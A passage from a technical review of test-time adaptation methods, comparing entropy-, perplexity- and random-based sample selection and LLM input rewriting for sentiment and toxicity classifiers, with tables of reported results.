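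To isolate the effect of which texts are chosen, an experimenter needs a random-selection control. This is a second run that learns from randomly chosen texts but uses the same source model, loss, trainable parameters, learning rate and number of steps. Both runs should learn from the same number of texts in each batch, because a filter may keep 10 of 32 tweets in one batch and 25 in the next. The simplest way is to run the filter first, record how many texts it keeps in each batch, and have the control pick that many at random. If the filter also weights its texts, the control should use the same weights in shuffled order.

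Even then, the two runs may move the weights by different amounts. Entropy minimisation hardly changes near-certain predictions, so under plain gradient descent a run that uses only extremely confident texts tends to stay closer to the source model. The experimenter should also report how far each run's final weights are from the source weights and, if the distances differ a lot, repeat the comparison with adjusted learning rates.

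This experiment would take little compute. The SemEval test set divides into 645 batches of 32 tweets, and the comparison would need one run each with no adaptation, adaptation on all tweets, adaptation on confident tweets and adaptation on uncertain tweets, plus several runs on random samples with different seeds. An accuracy of 45% on 20,632 tweets has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so a difference of a point or two should be detectable. A search for text studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compares random with entropy-based selection, and none that attributes the failure of a selection rule to overfitting on local cues. The closest evidence comes from images, or from text experiments without a random run.

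### EATA and the case for confident samples

EATA learns from a sample only if it passes two tests. The first is an entropy threshold, which Niu and colleagues set at 40% of the maximum, or $E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$ for $C$ classes. Samples with entropy $H$ below the threshold get the weight

$$S = e^{E_0 - H},$$

and all others get zero.

Like CTTA-T's entropy limit, which is also 40% of the maximum, the threshold is much stricter with two classes than with many. The weighting also depends on the number of classes, because a sample with zero entropy counts $C^{0.4}$ times as much as one at the threshold. That is 16 times as much with 1,000 classes but only 1.3 times with two. In a sentiment or toxicity classifier, the weights would hardly matter, and nearly all the effect would come from the threshold.

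The second test removes redundant samples. EATA keeps a running average $m$ of its predictions on the samples it has learned from, and accepts a new prediction $p$ only if

$$\frac{p \cdot m}{\|p\|\,\|m\|} < \epsilon.$$

Niu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.4 for CIFAR-10, which has ten. If the average is even across all $C$ classes, a fully confident prediction scores $1/\sqrt{C}$. This is 0.03 for 1,000 classes and 0.32 for ten, so the prediction passes in both cases. But the score rises to 0.58 for three sentiment classes and 0.71 for two, so a developer who used the CIFAR-10 setting on a balanced stream of reviews would reject every confident prediction, and the model would learn nothing. When the average is uneven, the test is more likely to accept predictions of classes that have been rare among recent updates. This could counteract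 a long run of harmless comments, but it also makes the test more likely to accept unusual predictions that are wrong.

The entropy threshold comes from an experiment on photographs with moderate noise. Niu and colleagues sorted the photographs by entropy, ran Tent on a chosen percentage from either the confident or the uncertain end, and tested the adapted network on all of them. Confident photographs helped more than uncertain ones, and very uncertain ones could lower accuracy. The two runs used the same number of photographs at each percentage, but a fair test also needs a run on that number of random photographs, which the main paper doesn't report. If random photographs had done as well as confident ones, the right rule would be to drop only the few most uncertain photographs.

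A second experiment added EATA's tests to Tent one at a time. The table gives each version's error on photographs with Gaussian noise and the number of photographs it learned from.

| Rule | Error, moderate noise | Photographs used | Error, severe noise | Photographs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (Tent) | 45.3% | 50,000 | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| Entropy threshold and weights | 43.0% | 37,943 | 65.7% | 26,694 |
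| Redundancy test as well | 42.6% | 29,051 | 65.0% | 19,121 |

Under severe noise, the entropy rule cut the error by 5.9 points while using about half of the photographs. More data isn't always better, then, but the gain could come from using better photographs or from updating the model less. The redundancy test then removed another 28% of the photographs, and the error changed by less than a point. Perhaps removing a random 28% would have had just as little effect.

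EATA improves on Tent by a fairly large margin on this kind of data. Averaged over 15 kinds of severe damage, the error was 82.0% without adaptation, 57.4% with Tent and 51.9% with both of EATA's tests. The advantage grows with the length of the stream. In tests of the full method, including its penalty on movement, EATA was 1.1 points more accurate than Tent on 256 noisy photographs and 6.7 points more accurate on 10,000. The gap widens either because EATA's good updates accumulate or because Tent's bad ones do.

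Moderately uncertain samples seem to be worth keeping. EATA worked best with an entropy threshold between 40% and 50% of the maximum, and stricter thresholds lowered accuracy. Niu and colleagues suggest that stricter thresholds leave too few samples to learn from.

Later work often reuses the filter without retesting it. Shamsi and colleagues deliberately kept DeYO's selection rule fixed, so their experiments compare only the updates. *Adapt in the Wild* names gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, as the other obvious remedy for collapse. Clipping would be a useful second control, because if clipped updates on all samples did as well as full updates on confident ones, the filter's benefit would have little to do with whether its pseudo-labels are correct.

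*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends EATA and repeats the comparison of confident and uncertain photographs, again without a run on randomly chosen ones. They point out that an entropy loss makes a model more confident even about inputs that are truly ambiguous. Their method instead rewards agreement between the full network and randomly thinned copies of it. Where the copies predict different labels, it lowers the model's confidence.

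### When confident samples are wrong

A confidence filter can fail by rejecting useful samples and by accepting misclassified ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. On ImageNet-C, DeYO learned from 13.7% of the images, and the network's predictions were wrong for about a third of those. EATA learned from 11.7% of the images, and the predictions were wrong for 40% of those.

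DualTTA measures how the probability of the predicted class changes under two alterations. The first is DeYO's patch shuffling, which should change a prediction that depends on the object. The second leaves the object in place but randomly changes the average and spread of the features in an early layer, which is roughly like changing an image's colour and contrast. This should not change a correct prediction much.

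DualTTA then treats three kinds of prediction differently:

- If the probability falls by more than 0.4 under shuffling and by less than 0.7 under restyling, the prediction is probably right, and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
- If it falls by less than 0.4 under shuffling and by more than 0.7 under restyling, the prediction is probably wrong, and DualTTA raises its entropy, at half strength.
- It ignores all other predictions.

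If a network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 after shuffling but only to 0.85 after restyling, DualTTA makes the network more confident in that prediction. If the probability stays at 0.80 after shuffling but drops to 0.15 after restyling, DualTTA makes the network less confident. A probability can fall by more than 0.7 only if it starts above 0.7, so the second group consists entirely of fairly confident predictions, which are the errors an entropy filter is likely to let through.

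The table gives accuracy in percent. Office-Home and PACS contain pictures of objects in several styles, such as photographs, clip art and sketches.

| Test set | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | DeYO | DualTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, average | 63.46 | 56.51 | 60.65 | 77.98 | 82.12 |
| Digits, worst group | 20.14 | 8.99 | 17.59 | 65.59 | 68.82 |
| Waterbirds, average | 81.81 | 83.63 | 80.65 | 87.17 | 88.44 |
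| Waterbirds, worst group | 62.90 | 54.99 | 52.18 | 71.98 | 72.53 |
| Office-Home | 59.14 | 61.08 | 52.34 | 59.08 | 61.51 |
| PACS | 72.34 | 74.96 | 72.46 | 75.16 | 76.02 |

DualTTA did best throughout, but by varying margins. On Office-Home it beat DeYO by 2.4 points and Tent, which learns from every image, by only 0.4. EATA lost almost seven points there. Only 49% of the predictions for its selected images were correct, compared with 59% for the source network on the whole set. Selecting images at random might well have given EATA better pseudo-labels than its filter did. The redundancy test may be the cause, because it favours predictions of rare classes.

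Nguyen and colleagues also checked the predictions in both groups against the true labels, using 50,000 images with impulse noise. In the "probably right" group, 71% of the predictions were correct. This is a clear success, because the two source networks with a usable baseline are right on only 22% and 36% of such images before adaptation. In the other group, 82% of the predictions were wrong, which is less impressive because the same networks would get between 64% and 78% of a random set wrong.

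Raising the entropy of the second group improved accuracy by 1.5 points on the digits, 0.5 on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home. A similar addition to EATA gained 1.0 to 3.4 points. If the second group contains errors based on a cue, raising its entropy weakens that cue's influence. But raising the entropy of almost any images would also slow the growth of the network's confidence, which may help by itself. A run that raised the entropy of random images would separate the two effects, but the main paper reports no random selection for either group.

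On ImageNet-C, DualTTA was the most accurate method with two of three networks. With the third, EATA was more accurate (45.4% against 41.8%). When the class proportions changed during the stream, DualTTA was the most accurate with only one of the three. A text version would often face such changes. Paraphrases could replace the restyling, but, as with DeYO, no single edit reliably removes the real evidence from a text.

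### Learning from text that surprises the model

Research on language models has produced the opposite advice. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, found that a model learned more from inputs it found hard to predict. Their method, TLM, trains on the question itself and never on the model's answer. For an input of $T$ tokens, it lowers the perplexity

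$$P(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the three tokens of an input, the probabilities multiply to 0.001 and the perplexity is 10. The model's average uncertainty per token is the same as if ten tokens were equally likely.

TLM skips inputs with a perplexity below $P_0 = e^3$, or about 20, and multiplies the loss of the others by $0.1\,P(x)/P_0$. An input with a perplexity of 40 gets twice the weight of one with 20. The loss is the perplexity rather than its logarithm, so its gradient also grows with $P(x)$. If the code treats the weight as a constant, the input with a perplexity of 40 therefore produces a gradient about four times as large as the one with 20, given the same gradient of log-perplexity. TLM updates only low-rank adapters.

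Hu and colleagues compared high-perplexity inputs with low-perplexity ones, as Niu and colleagues had done with entropy. They ranked the inputs by perplexity, trained on between 10% and 100% of them, starting from either the highest or the lowest, and tested on all of them. Training on high-perplexity inputs helped more, and training on those with very low perplexity could do harm. Again, the main paper reports no run on randomly chosen inputs.

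They also ran TLM with and without its selection rule on Llama-3-8B, using four sets of specialist questions with written answers. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces.

| Questions | No adaptation | All inputs | High perplexity, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.2450 | 0.3190 | 0.3212 |
| Agriculture | 0.0834 | 0.1255 | 0.1319 |
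| Medicine | 0.1265 | 0.2326 | 0.2372 |
| Finance | 0.2329 | 0.3222 | 0.3242 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from training on the inputs, with or without selection. Selection accounts for 13% of the gain on agriculture and between 2% and 4% on the other sets. The selection rule dropped only 228 of 5,000 inputs, so the comparison in the last column is mostly a test of the weighting. No run shuffled the weights, so even this small improvement could come from a change in the size of the updates.

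In another experiment, TLM updated the model every 100 questions as it answered them. As the model adapted, more inputs fell below the threshold, so TLM trained on only 1,514 of the 5,000. Scores still rose on all four sets, for example from 0.2450 to 0.2787 on geography. The most informative comparison would have been with 1,514 randomly chosen inputs, but the experiment didn't include that or a run of TLM on all inputs.

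EATA and TLM give seemingly contradictory advice because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. EATA uses entropy, which measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label, while TLM uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words in the text. When a language model predicts "good" and the tweet has "bussin", training on the tweet corrects a real error because the actual word is known. But when a classifier is split between positive and neutral, there is no label to correct it, so entropy minimisation makes it more certain of its guess whether or not the guess is right.

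The two measures can also disagree on the same text. "no cap this slaps" may be hard to predict for a language model trained on product reviews, but a classifier that has learned the slang might still label it positive with high confidence. "It arrived on Tuesday" is easy to predict word by word, but a classifier trained on star ratings may be very uncertain how to label it. A rule that prefers hard-to-predict inputs would keep the first and perhaps drop the second, regardless of the classifier's confidence.

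Learning the words of a text doesn't guarantee a better label. Hu and colleagues assume that a step that makes the input $x$ more likely usually also makes the right answer $y$ more likely, which for a small step requires

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln p(y \mid x) \ge 0.$$

They checked this with true answers on 400 batches of 50 specialist questions, and it held for 98.75% of the batches. But a geography question shares vocabulary with its answer, while a review may share no words with the label "negative". A model that relies on a misleading cue may therefore still rely on it after learning to predict the review better.

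LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, is the closest of their tests to classification. TLM raised all four models' accuracy on it by 0.9 to 3.8 points. Hu and colleagues don't report how much of this gain came from sample selection. To use the method with a BERT classifier, a developer would also need to keep BERT's original word-prediction layer and replace next-word perplexity with a similar score for masked words.

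The same study tested entropy minimisation on generated answers, where the model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. This usually made results worse, and filtering by confidence often made them worse still. On three sets of reasoning problems and four models, EATA, which uses such a filter, scored below Tent in nine of twelve cases. One small model solved 77.6% of a set of arithmetic problems without adaptation, 77.3% with Tent and 0.3% with EATA. One exception was geography with Llama-2-13B, where EATA beat TLM. EATA differs from Tent in more than its filter, so its lower scores don't show that confident answers were the wrong ones to learn from.

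### Random choice as a defence against a temporary pattern

Random selection can also be a method in its own right. If neighbouring samples resemble one another, a model that learns from the latest batch may learn a pattern that soon disappears. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, addressed this for images and sensor data with a small memory, filled partly at random and balanced by predicted class. It holds 64 samples. For each new sample, the method works as follows:

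1. The model predicts a class and adds one to $n$, the number of samples it has assigned to that class so far.
2. If the memory has room, the sample goes in.
3. If the memory is full and the class isn't among the largest there, the sample replaces a random one from a largest class.
4. Otherwise, the sample replaces a random one of its own class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of samples of that class in the memory.
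5. After every 64 samples, the model takes one entropy step on the contents of the memory.

Step 4 is reservoir sampling, which gives early and late samples the same chance of being in the memory. Suppose each of the first $n-1$ samples of a class has a chance of $m/(n-1)$. When the next one arrives, a stored sample is replaced with probability $\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n}$, so its chance becomes

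$$\frac{m}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{m}{n},$$

the same as for the newcomer. This is exact while $m$ stays fixed, and only approximate while step 3 is still changing the balance.

Suppose the classifier has labelled the 200 unhappy tweets about the football club negative, along with 200 earlier tweets. With three classes, about 21 of the 64 places in the memory go to negative tweets, and about half of those hold tweets about the club. The club's name would then appear in about a sixth of the memory, compared with every tweet in the latest batch, so its association with the negative label would still be present but much diluted.

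When the true classes are uneven, balancing the memory by predicted class can make the model learn from a larger share of wrong pseudo-labels than a purely random memory would. Suppose 84.5% of reviews are positive and 10% are neutral, and the classifier recognises 60% of the neutral ones but also labels 5% of the positive ones neutral. Leaving aside negative reviews, about 41% of its "neutral" predictions are then wrong. These "neutral" predictions make up about a tenth of all predictions in the stream but a third of the balanced memory.

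On damaged CIFAR-10 images in a temporally correlated order, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, about 15 points below the best earlier method. On shuffled images the errors were nearly equal, at 17.6% against 17.8%. This would be expected if the memory helps mainly by breaking up runs of similar samples. But NOTE also replaces batch normalisation with a version that depends less on the current batch, and both comparisons are between complete methods, so they do not isolate the memory's effect. Text Transformers have no batch normalisation, so only the memory would carry over to them. SoTTA's class-balanced memory did not prevent large losses on the changing question-answering streams, though SoTTA's other parts may have contributed to those losses.

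### A random control for altered copies of one image

Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, compare entropy with random choice as ways to select altered copies of a single image, not to choose which test images a model should learn from. They explicitly exclude methods that adapt on whole batches, such as Tent.

The methods studied use CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. For each test image, they make 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies, called views. They keep the views whose predictions have the lowest entropy and average those predictions. Some methods then take one gradient step to lower the entropy of the average, and restore the original weights before the next image.

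Sukumar and Thayasiyam varied one stage at a time on ImageNet-A. Selecting views accounted for 18.94 points of accuracy, and how they were combined accounted for 2.13. The gradient step contributed −0.03 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from making no update. One reason is that the entropy loss has no gradient for a view with a completely certain prediction, so a confidence filter keeps the views that contribute least to the update.

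They then tested how well entropy works on errors that selection could correct, meaning images for which the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view gives the correct prediction. These make up between 49% and 73% of all errors. The test compared one correct and one incorrect view of the same image, chosen at random. Across all images, the correct view had the lower entropy 79% of the time with one image encoder and 74% with another. On the correctable errors, the figure was at chance level, 50%, with both encoders.

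This could have been an artefact, because an image counts as an error only if its confident views are wrong together. To rule that out, Sukumar and Thayasiyam used half of the views to identify the errors and the other half to test the ranking. On these images, selecting by entropy gave 20.15% accuracy, random selection 17.17%, and selection with the true labels 84.03%. Entropy improved on random selection by 2.98 points (95% interval 1.28 to 4.72), less than a twentieth of the gain from using the true labels.

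Entropy doesn't show which class a prediction favors, so an image crop that the model is 90% sure is "cat" gets the same score as one it is 90% sure is "dog". Information from outside the model's predictions can help. Ranking crops partly by how much of the original image they cover improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, by 0.98 points on average over all 15. The direct parallel for text is choosing among several rewrites of one review, where the program might record how much of the original each rewrite preserves.

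The audit also suggests that a filter for test samples is better judged by whether it picks useful samples for the errors that adaptation could still correct, such as errors on the conflicting texts in the two-cue example. A filter can look good over a whole dataset because confident predictions are usually right on easy inputs.

### Random choice when true labels are available

*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) also includes a random control, in this case for deciding when to ask a person for a label. It adapts image classifiers by entropy minimisation and allows one true label for every two batches on average. It compares three ways of choosing the batches: at random, at even intervals, or when an unusually large share of the predictions is confident. With the same number of labels, the confidence rule generally did best, while random and even spacing gave similar results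 to each other.

Huzaifa and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which image to ask about within the selected batch. Asking about the most uncertain image worked worst. Asking about the image whose prediction differed most between the current model and a slow average of its past versions worked better. TLM's rule of favoring surprising inputs therefore doesn't carry over to images with uncertain labels, even when the true label is provided. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain images are often too ambiguous for the model to learn from in a single update.

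The labels mattered more than their timing. With one label for every five batches, or one image in 320, the error on drawings and other renditions of objects fell from 58.0% to 53.9% with one network, and the error on sketches fell from 66.8% to 59.1% with another. No study here repeats this on text, but labelling at the same rate would require only about 64 labels for the whole SemEval test set.

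### Where each rule helped or harmed

In the table, "no random run" means that the main paper reports none.

| Rule | Helped or harmed | Data type | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident samples, EATA | Helped under noise, blur and similar damage | Images | All samples, so unequal numbers; no random run |
| Most confident against most uncertain fraction | Confident helped more; very uncertain could harm | Images with noise | Equal numbers; no random run |
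| Confident samples, EATA | Harmed on Office-Home and in the worst Waterbirds group | Images with new styles or a known cue | No adaptation and all samples; no random run |
| Two stability tests, DualTTA | Helped on known cues and new styles; mixed when class proportions changed | Images | Other complete methods; no random run |
| Confident samples, in CTTA-T | Worse than no filter | Text, question answering with changing tasks | No filter; no random run |
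| Confident answers, EATA | Mostly harmed, often more than Tent | Text, reasoning problems | No adaptation and Tent; no random run |
| High-perplexity inputs, TLM | Helped slightly beyond training on all inputs | Text, written answers | All inputs, nearly equal numbers; no random run |
| Random memory balanced by predicted class, NOTE | Helped when neighbouring samples were similar; little difference after shuffling | Images | Other complete methods, not matched for selection |
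| Low-entropy views | Helped overall; barely better than random on correctable errors | Altered copies of one image | Random views |
| Confident batches for labelling | Generally helped | Images with some true labels | Random batches, equal number of labels |
| Most uncertain image for labelling | Worst of three rules | Images with some true labels | Two other rules; no random run |

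## Large language models: adapting their weights, or using them to rewrite the input

A BERT classifier has one output per class, so there is only one set of probabilities whose entropy can be lowered. A large language model can classify a review by generating the word "positive" or "negative" from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, so a developer who wants to adapt it must first decide which probabilities to measure. The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and have a language model rewrite each input to look more like the source data.

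### Three places to measure uncertainty

Suppose the model's next token is "positive" with probability 0.27, "negative" with 0.03 and "The" with 0.70, because it may answer with a full sentence. If we keep only the two label words and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, they become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.325 nats. The entropy over all three tokens is 0.708 nats, mostly because of uncertainty about whether the answer will be one word or a sentence.

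Minimising these two entropies can have opposite effects. By the formula $p_k(\ln p_k + H)$, a step on all three tokens raises the score of "The" by 0.25 and lowers those of "positive" and "negative" by 0.16 and 0.08, respectively. The model becomes more likely to answer in a full sentence, and the lead of "positive" over "negative" shrinks. A step on the label words alone would widen that lead.

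Longer answers make this worse. *SLM-TTA* (2025), which adapts models that process speech, adds up the entropy of every generated token. If a model answered "The review is positive", only the last word would depend on the sentiment, so most of that sum would come from the phrasing.

The third option is to measure how surprising the input is, as TLM does with perplexity. How surprise relates to output entropy depends on the prompt's format. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measures the entropy of a model's next-token prediction, appends a token sampled from that prediction, and measures the entropy again. In a chat format, the entropy fell even when the token was no more surprising than expected. Outside that format, it drifted only after unusually surprising or unsurprising tokens. An entropy threshold that works with one prompt may therefore fail with another, even on the same reviews.

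### SyTTA: learning from the question and the start of the answer

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *You only need 4 extra tokens*, combine input perplexity with output entropy in a method called SyTTA. It adapts to a whole set of questions from one field before answering any of them:

1. The original model generates the first few tokens of an answer to each question, usually 4 or 16.
2. The input loss is the logarithm of the question's perplexity. As in TLM, easy questions don't count towards this loss and harder ones get extra weight.
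3. The output loss is the entropy of each generated token, added up, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. A weighted sum of the two losses updates low-rank adapters.
5. After one pass through the questions, the weights stay fixed while the model answers them. It returns to its original weights before the next field.

In a variant, the adapting model writes the opening tokens itself. That was less stable and, on average, no better.

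If $p_t$ is the adapted model's prediction at token $t$ and $r_t$ the original model's, the output loss is

$$L_{\text{out}} = \sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big[H(p_t) + \lambda\sum_a p_t(a)\ln\frac{p_t(a)}{r_t(a)}\Big],$$

with $\lambda = 0.16$ for three of the four models tested. The penalty becomes large when the adapted model favours a token that the original considered nearly impossible. That is useful in free text, where most of the vocabulary is nearly impossible at any point, but it offers little protection when both labels are plausible. Take "Broke in a week" again, with an original probability of 0.30 for positive. Raising it to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.61 to 0.24, so the model gains by becoming certain of the wrong answer. Anti-CF's penalty, which swaps the roles of the two models, made the same move costly.

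The weighting of the two losses is also odd. Xu, Yao and colleagues say it keeps the losses on a comparable scale, but it makes each loss's weight proportional to its size, which magnifies any imbalance. If a tweet has an input loss of 3 and an output loss of 0.3, the weights are 1.82 and 0.18, and the input term becomes 100 times as large as the output term instead of 10 times. A classifier that gives confident one-word answers would then learn almost entirely from the words of the tweet.

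The table gives average scores on agriculture, geography, medicine and finance questions. The scores measure how much the wording of an answer overlaps with that of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. SyTTA uses four tokens generated by the original model.

| Model | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | TLM | SyTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.48 | 4.30 | 2.70 | 23.20 | 24.06 |
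| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.51 | 4.73 | 6.10 | 24.96 | 25.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.96 | 18.92 | 18.23 | 23.81 | 27.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 18.23 | 18.97 | 15.31 | 25.37 | 27.10 |

Minimizing entropy alone ruined both Llama models. TLM, which uses only the input, achieved most of SyTTA's gain on these questions, and nearly all of it with Llama-3.1-8B. SyTTA's lead was larger on general instructions, at 2.3 to 6.9 points.

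With the smallest model, SyTTA did worse than TLM on the medical questions, scoring 17.59 against 24.29. Xu, Yao and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's synthetic text. SyTTA also did worse on average with 16 tokens than with four. The abstract claims a gain of over 120% on agriculture for Qwen-2.5-7B with four tokens, but the paper's results with four tokens are 87% and 106%. Only runs with eight or 16 tokens pass 120%.

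These are all generation results. A model can raise its overlap score by answering more briefly, in the style of the references, without getting more facts right. The paper's second measure, which compares embeddings, can miss a collapse. On agriculture with the smallest model, Tent cut the overlap score from 8.34 to 0.98, but the embedding score only from 66.66 to 66.62. SyTTA has no reported classification accuracy, so its value for classifying sentiment or toxicity is unknown.

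### A learning rate for each layer and each prompt

Adapting to a single prompt leaves room for only a few gradient steps, so the learning rate has to be large, and a large rate can easily wreck the model. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, let a small network called ScaleNet set the rate. For each prompt $x$, the model gets fresh low-rank adapters, takes up to five steps to make the prompt more likely, answers, and discards the adapters. The update to layer $\ell$ at step $k$ is

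$$\phi_\ell^{(k+1)} = \phi_\ell^{(k)} + \eta\,s_\ell^{(k)}\,\nabla_{\phi_\ell}\ln p(x),$$

where $s_\ell^{(k)}$ is ScaleNet's multiplier, which can't be negative. ScaleNet computes it from the prompt's average features and the step number. It actually gives each layer two multipliers, one for each of the two attention matrices that have adapters.

Separate multipliers matter because layers can pull in different directions. For a small step, the log-probability of the right answer $y$ changes by about

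$$\eta\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\nabla_{\phi_\ell}\ln p(x)\cdot\nabla_{\phi_\ell}\ln p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the dot product is +2 in one layer and −3 in another. With equal rates, the sum is −1 and the answer becomes less likely. Setting the second layer's rate to zero raises the sum to +2, so the answer becomes more likely. A single multiplier for both layers can bring the sum closer to zero but can't make it positive.

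The method needs no labels at test time, but training ScaleNet requires them because the second gradient depends on $y$. Xu, Chen and Yin trained it on roughly 30,000 labelled examples for each pairing of dataset and model. A developer with that many labelled examples from the target could fine-tune the model on them instead, but the paper doesn't compare ScaleNet with this option.

The next table gives text-overlap scores from 0 to 1 after five steps, on 300 test prompts per dataset. The fixed rate is the same for every layer and step. AdaptEval is the collection of benchmarks that TLM and SyTTA also used.

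| Task and model | No adaptation | Fixed rate | Learned rate per step | Learned rate per step and layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, Qwen3-4B | 0.1700 | 0.1773 | 0.1864 | 0.2247 |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B | 0.7722 | 0.7634 | 0.5402 | 0.8306 |
| SQuAD, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7080 | 0.6532 | 0.7114 | 0.7353 |
| Questions without a passage, Qwen3-4B | 0.1320 | 0.1495 | 0.1041 | 0.1706 |
| Questions without a passage, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2766 | 0.0288 | 0.2674 | 0.2507 |
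| AdaptEval, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2327 | 0.0029 | 0.2223 | 0.2733 |

The fixed learning rate severely degraded the 70-billion-parameter model. Its average loss per answer token fell from 2.21 to 2.19 after one step, then rose to 5.85 after two and 11.50 after five. With ScaleNet's layer-wise rates, the loss was 1.66 after one step and 1.70 after five. But the fixed rate was a single hand-picked value, five times ScaleNet's base rate, and a lower one might have done less damage.

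ScaleNet is trained to minimize the loss on the correct answer, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better generated text. After one layer-wise step on AdaptEval, the large model had its lowest loss but an overlap score of 0.2237, below the 0.2327 it scored without adaptation. With Qwen on SQuAD, the learned per-step rates cut the score to 0.54, although multipliers of zero would have kept it at 0.77.

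The model generates its SQuAD answers here, so SQuAD counts as a generation task and its scores aren't comparable with the exact-match results in COLDQA. Xu, Chen and Yin suggest that SQuAD and the summaries improve more reliably because the prompt already contains most of the answer. They didn't separately test a task like classifying reviews by sentiment, where the text contains evidence for the label but usually not the word "negative".

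### Rewriting the text for a fixed classifier

Rewriting the input requires a second language model but no gradients. For in-context rewriting, O'Brien and colleagues show this model 16 random source examples and instruct it to paraphrase the new text as if it were one of them, changing details where necessary. If the new text is a tweet and the classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, the examples are product reviews.

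Song and colleagues worry about letting the rewriter change details. Their constrained prompt asks it to change only tone, sentence structure and similar features, and adds a clause specific to the task. For sentiment, the rewriter must preserve the polarity, its strength and its target. For toxicity, it must keep insults word for word. With either prompt, the rewriter produces four versions. The method averages BERT's probabilities over these and the original, while for T5 and Llama-2 it takes a majority vote over the five labels.

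The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. The rewriter is Stable Beluga 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, except in the last column. BERT learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, toxicity from CivilComments and topics from news articles.

| Test set | No rewriting | In-context | Constrained | Constrained, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, sentiment | 68.47 | 72.01 | 73.69 | 74.53 |
| DynaSent, sentiment | 42.71 | 48.63 | 44.91 | 58.29 |
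| SemEval, sentiment | 44.97 | 47.96 | 49.21 | 54.78 |
| ToxiGen, toxicity | 66.74 | 63.24 | 66.42 | 67.16 |
| AdvCivil, toxicity | 30.46 | 52.79 | 67.23 | 76.94 |
| ImplicitHate, toxicity | 64.53 | 66.49 | 64.59 | 62.67 |
| Tweets, news topic | 88.57 | 89.51 | 90.33 | 91.50 |

(GPT-4o's baselines on the last two sets differ slightly from those shown, so it may not have had exactly the same texts. The paper also tested Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 as rewriters but swaps their names between tables.)

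Averaged over the seven sets, accuracy is 58.1% without rewriting, 63.0% with in-context rewriting and 65.2% with the constrained version. Most of the gain comes from AdvCivil, whose comments contain deliberate misspellings such as "stuppid". Without AdvCivil, the averages are 62.7%, 64.6% and 64.9%, and the constraint adds only 0.2 points. Part of the gain on AdvCivil may come from correcting the misspellings. Translating the comments into German and back, which uses no source examples, raised BERT's accuracy from 30.5% to 43.2%.

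Labelling every SemEval tweet neutral gives 50.1% accuracy. Constrained rewriting by the small model gained four points but still fell just short of that baseline. Constrained rewriting by GPT-4o clearly exceeded it, so the quality of the rewriter matters. The prompt matters too, because GPT-4o without the constraint lowered BERT's accuracy on the tweets to 38.9%. Rewriting that helps one classifier may not help another. On SST-5, constrained rewriting by Stable Beluga lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 74.2% to 72.6%.

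### When the rewrite changes the label

Song and colleagues collected texts that their classifiers labelled correctly before rewriting but wrongly afterwards. The rewriter, working from product reviews, turned a tweet about a footballer who walked off with a tight calf into a sentence about a product that arrived with a slight defect. Another tweet, praising Nirvana's song "Stay Away", became advice to steer clear of the album. Such failures were most common in short texts, where it is hard to change the style without changing the meaning.

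Including the original in the average doesn't always stop bad rewrites from changing the prediction. Suppose BERT gives the football tweet 0.80 for neutral and 0.10 for negative, and gives each of four bad rewrites 0.30 and 0.60. The averages are then 0.40 for neutral and 0.50 for negative, so the predicted label changes to negative. Four rewrites from the same model and prompt may well share a mistake, so they are weaker evidence than four independent rewrites. Song and colleagues don't report how often a rewrite changes the true label. Having people relabel a few hundred rewrites would give an estimate.

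### Adapting a small classifier before deployment

A developer can also freeze the language model and train a small classifier on its features. Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, did this with labelled Yelp and Amazon reviews and unlabelled target texts that were also the test texts. All the adaptation happens before deployment, so this is domain adaptation rather than test-time adaptation.

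They compared three additions to ordinary training. Adversarial alignment trains a second network to tell source features from target features, and trains the classifier's layers to make the two hard to tell apart. Distribution matching reduces a measured distance between the two sets of features. A contrastive loss pulls together source texts with the same label and uses no target text.

On film-review sentences from SST-2, none of this gave a consistent gain. The largest gain in macro F1 was 0.003 and the largest loss was 0.028. (The paper's text describes all differences as within 0.006, but its table shows larger ones.) Results on financial news varied far more. The columns are three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, plus FinBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on financial text.

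| Training | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
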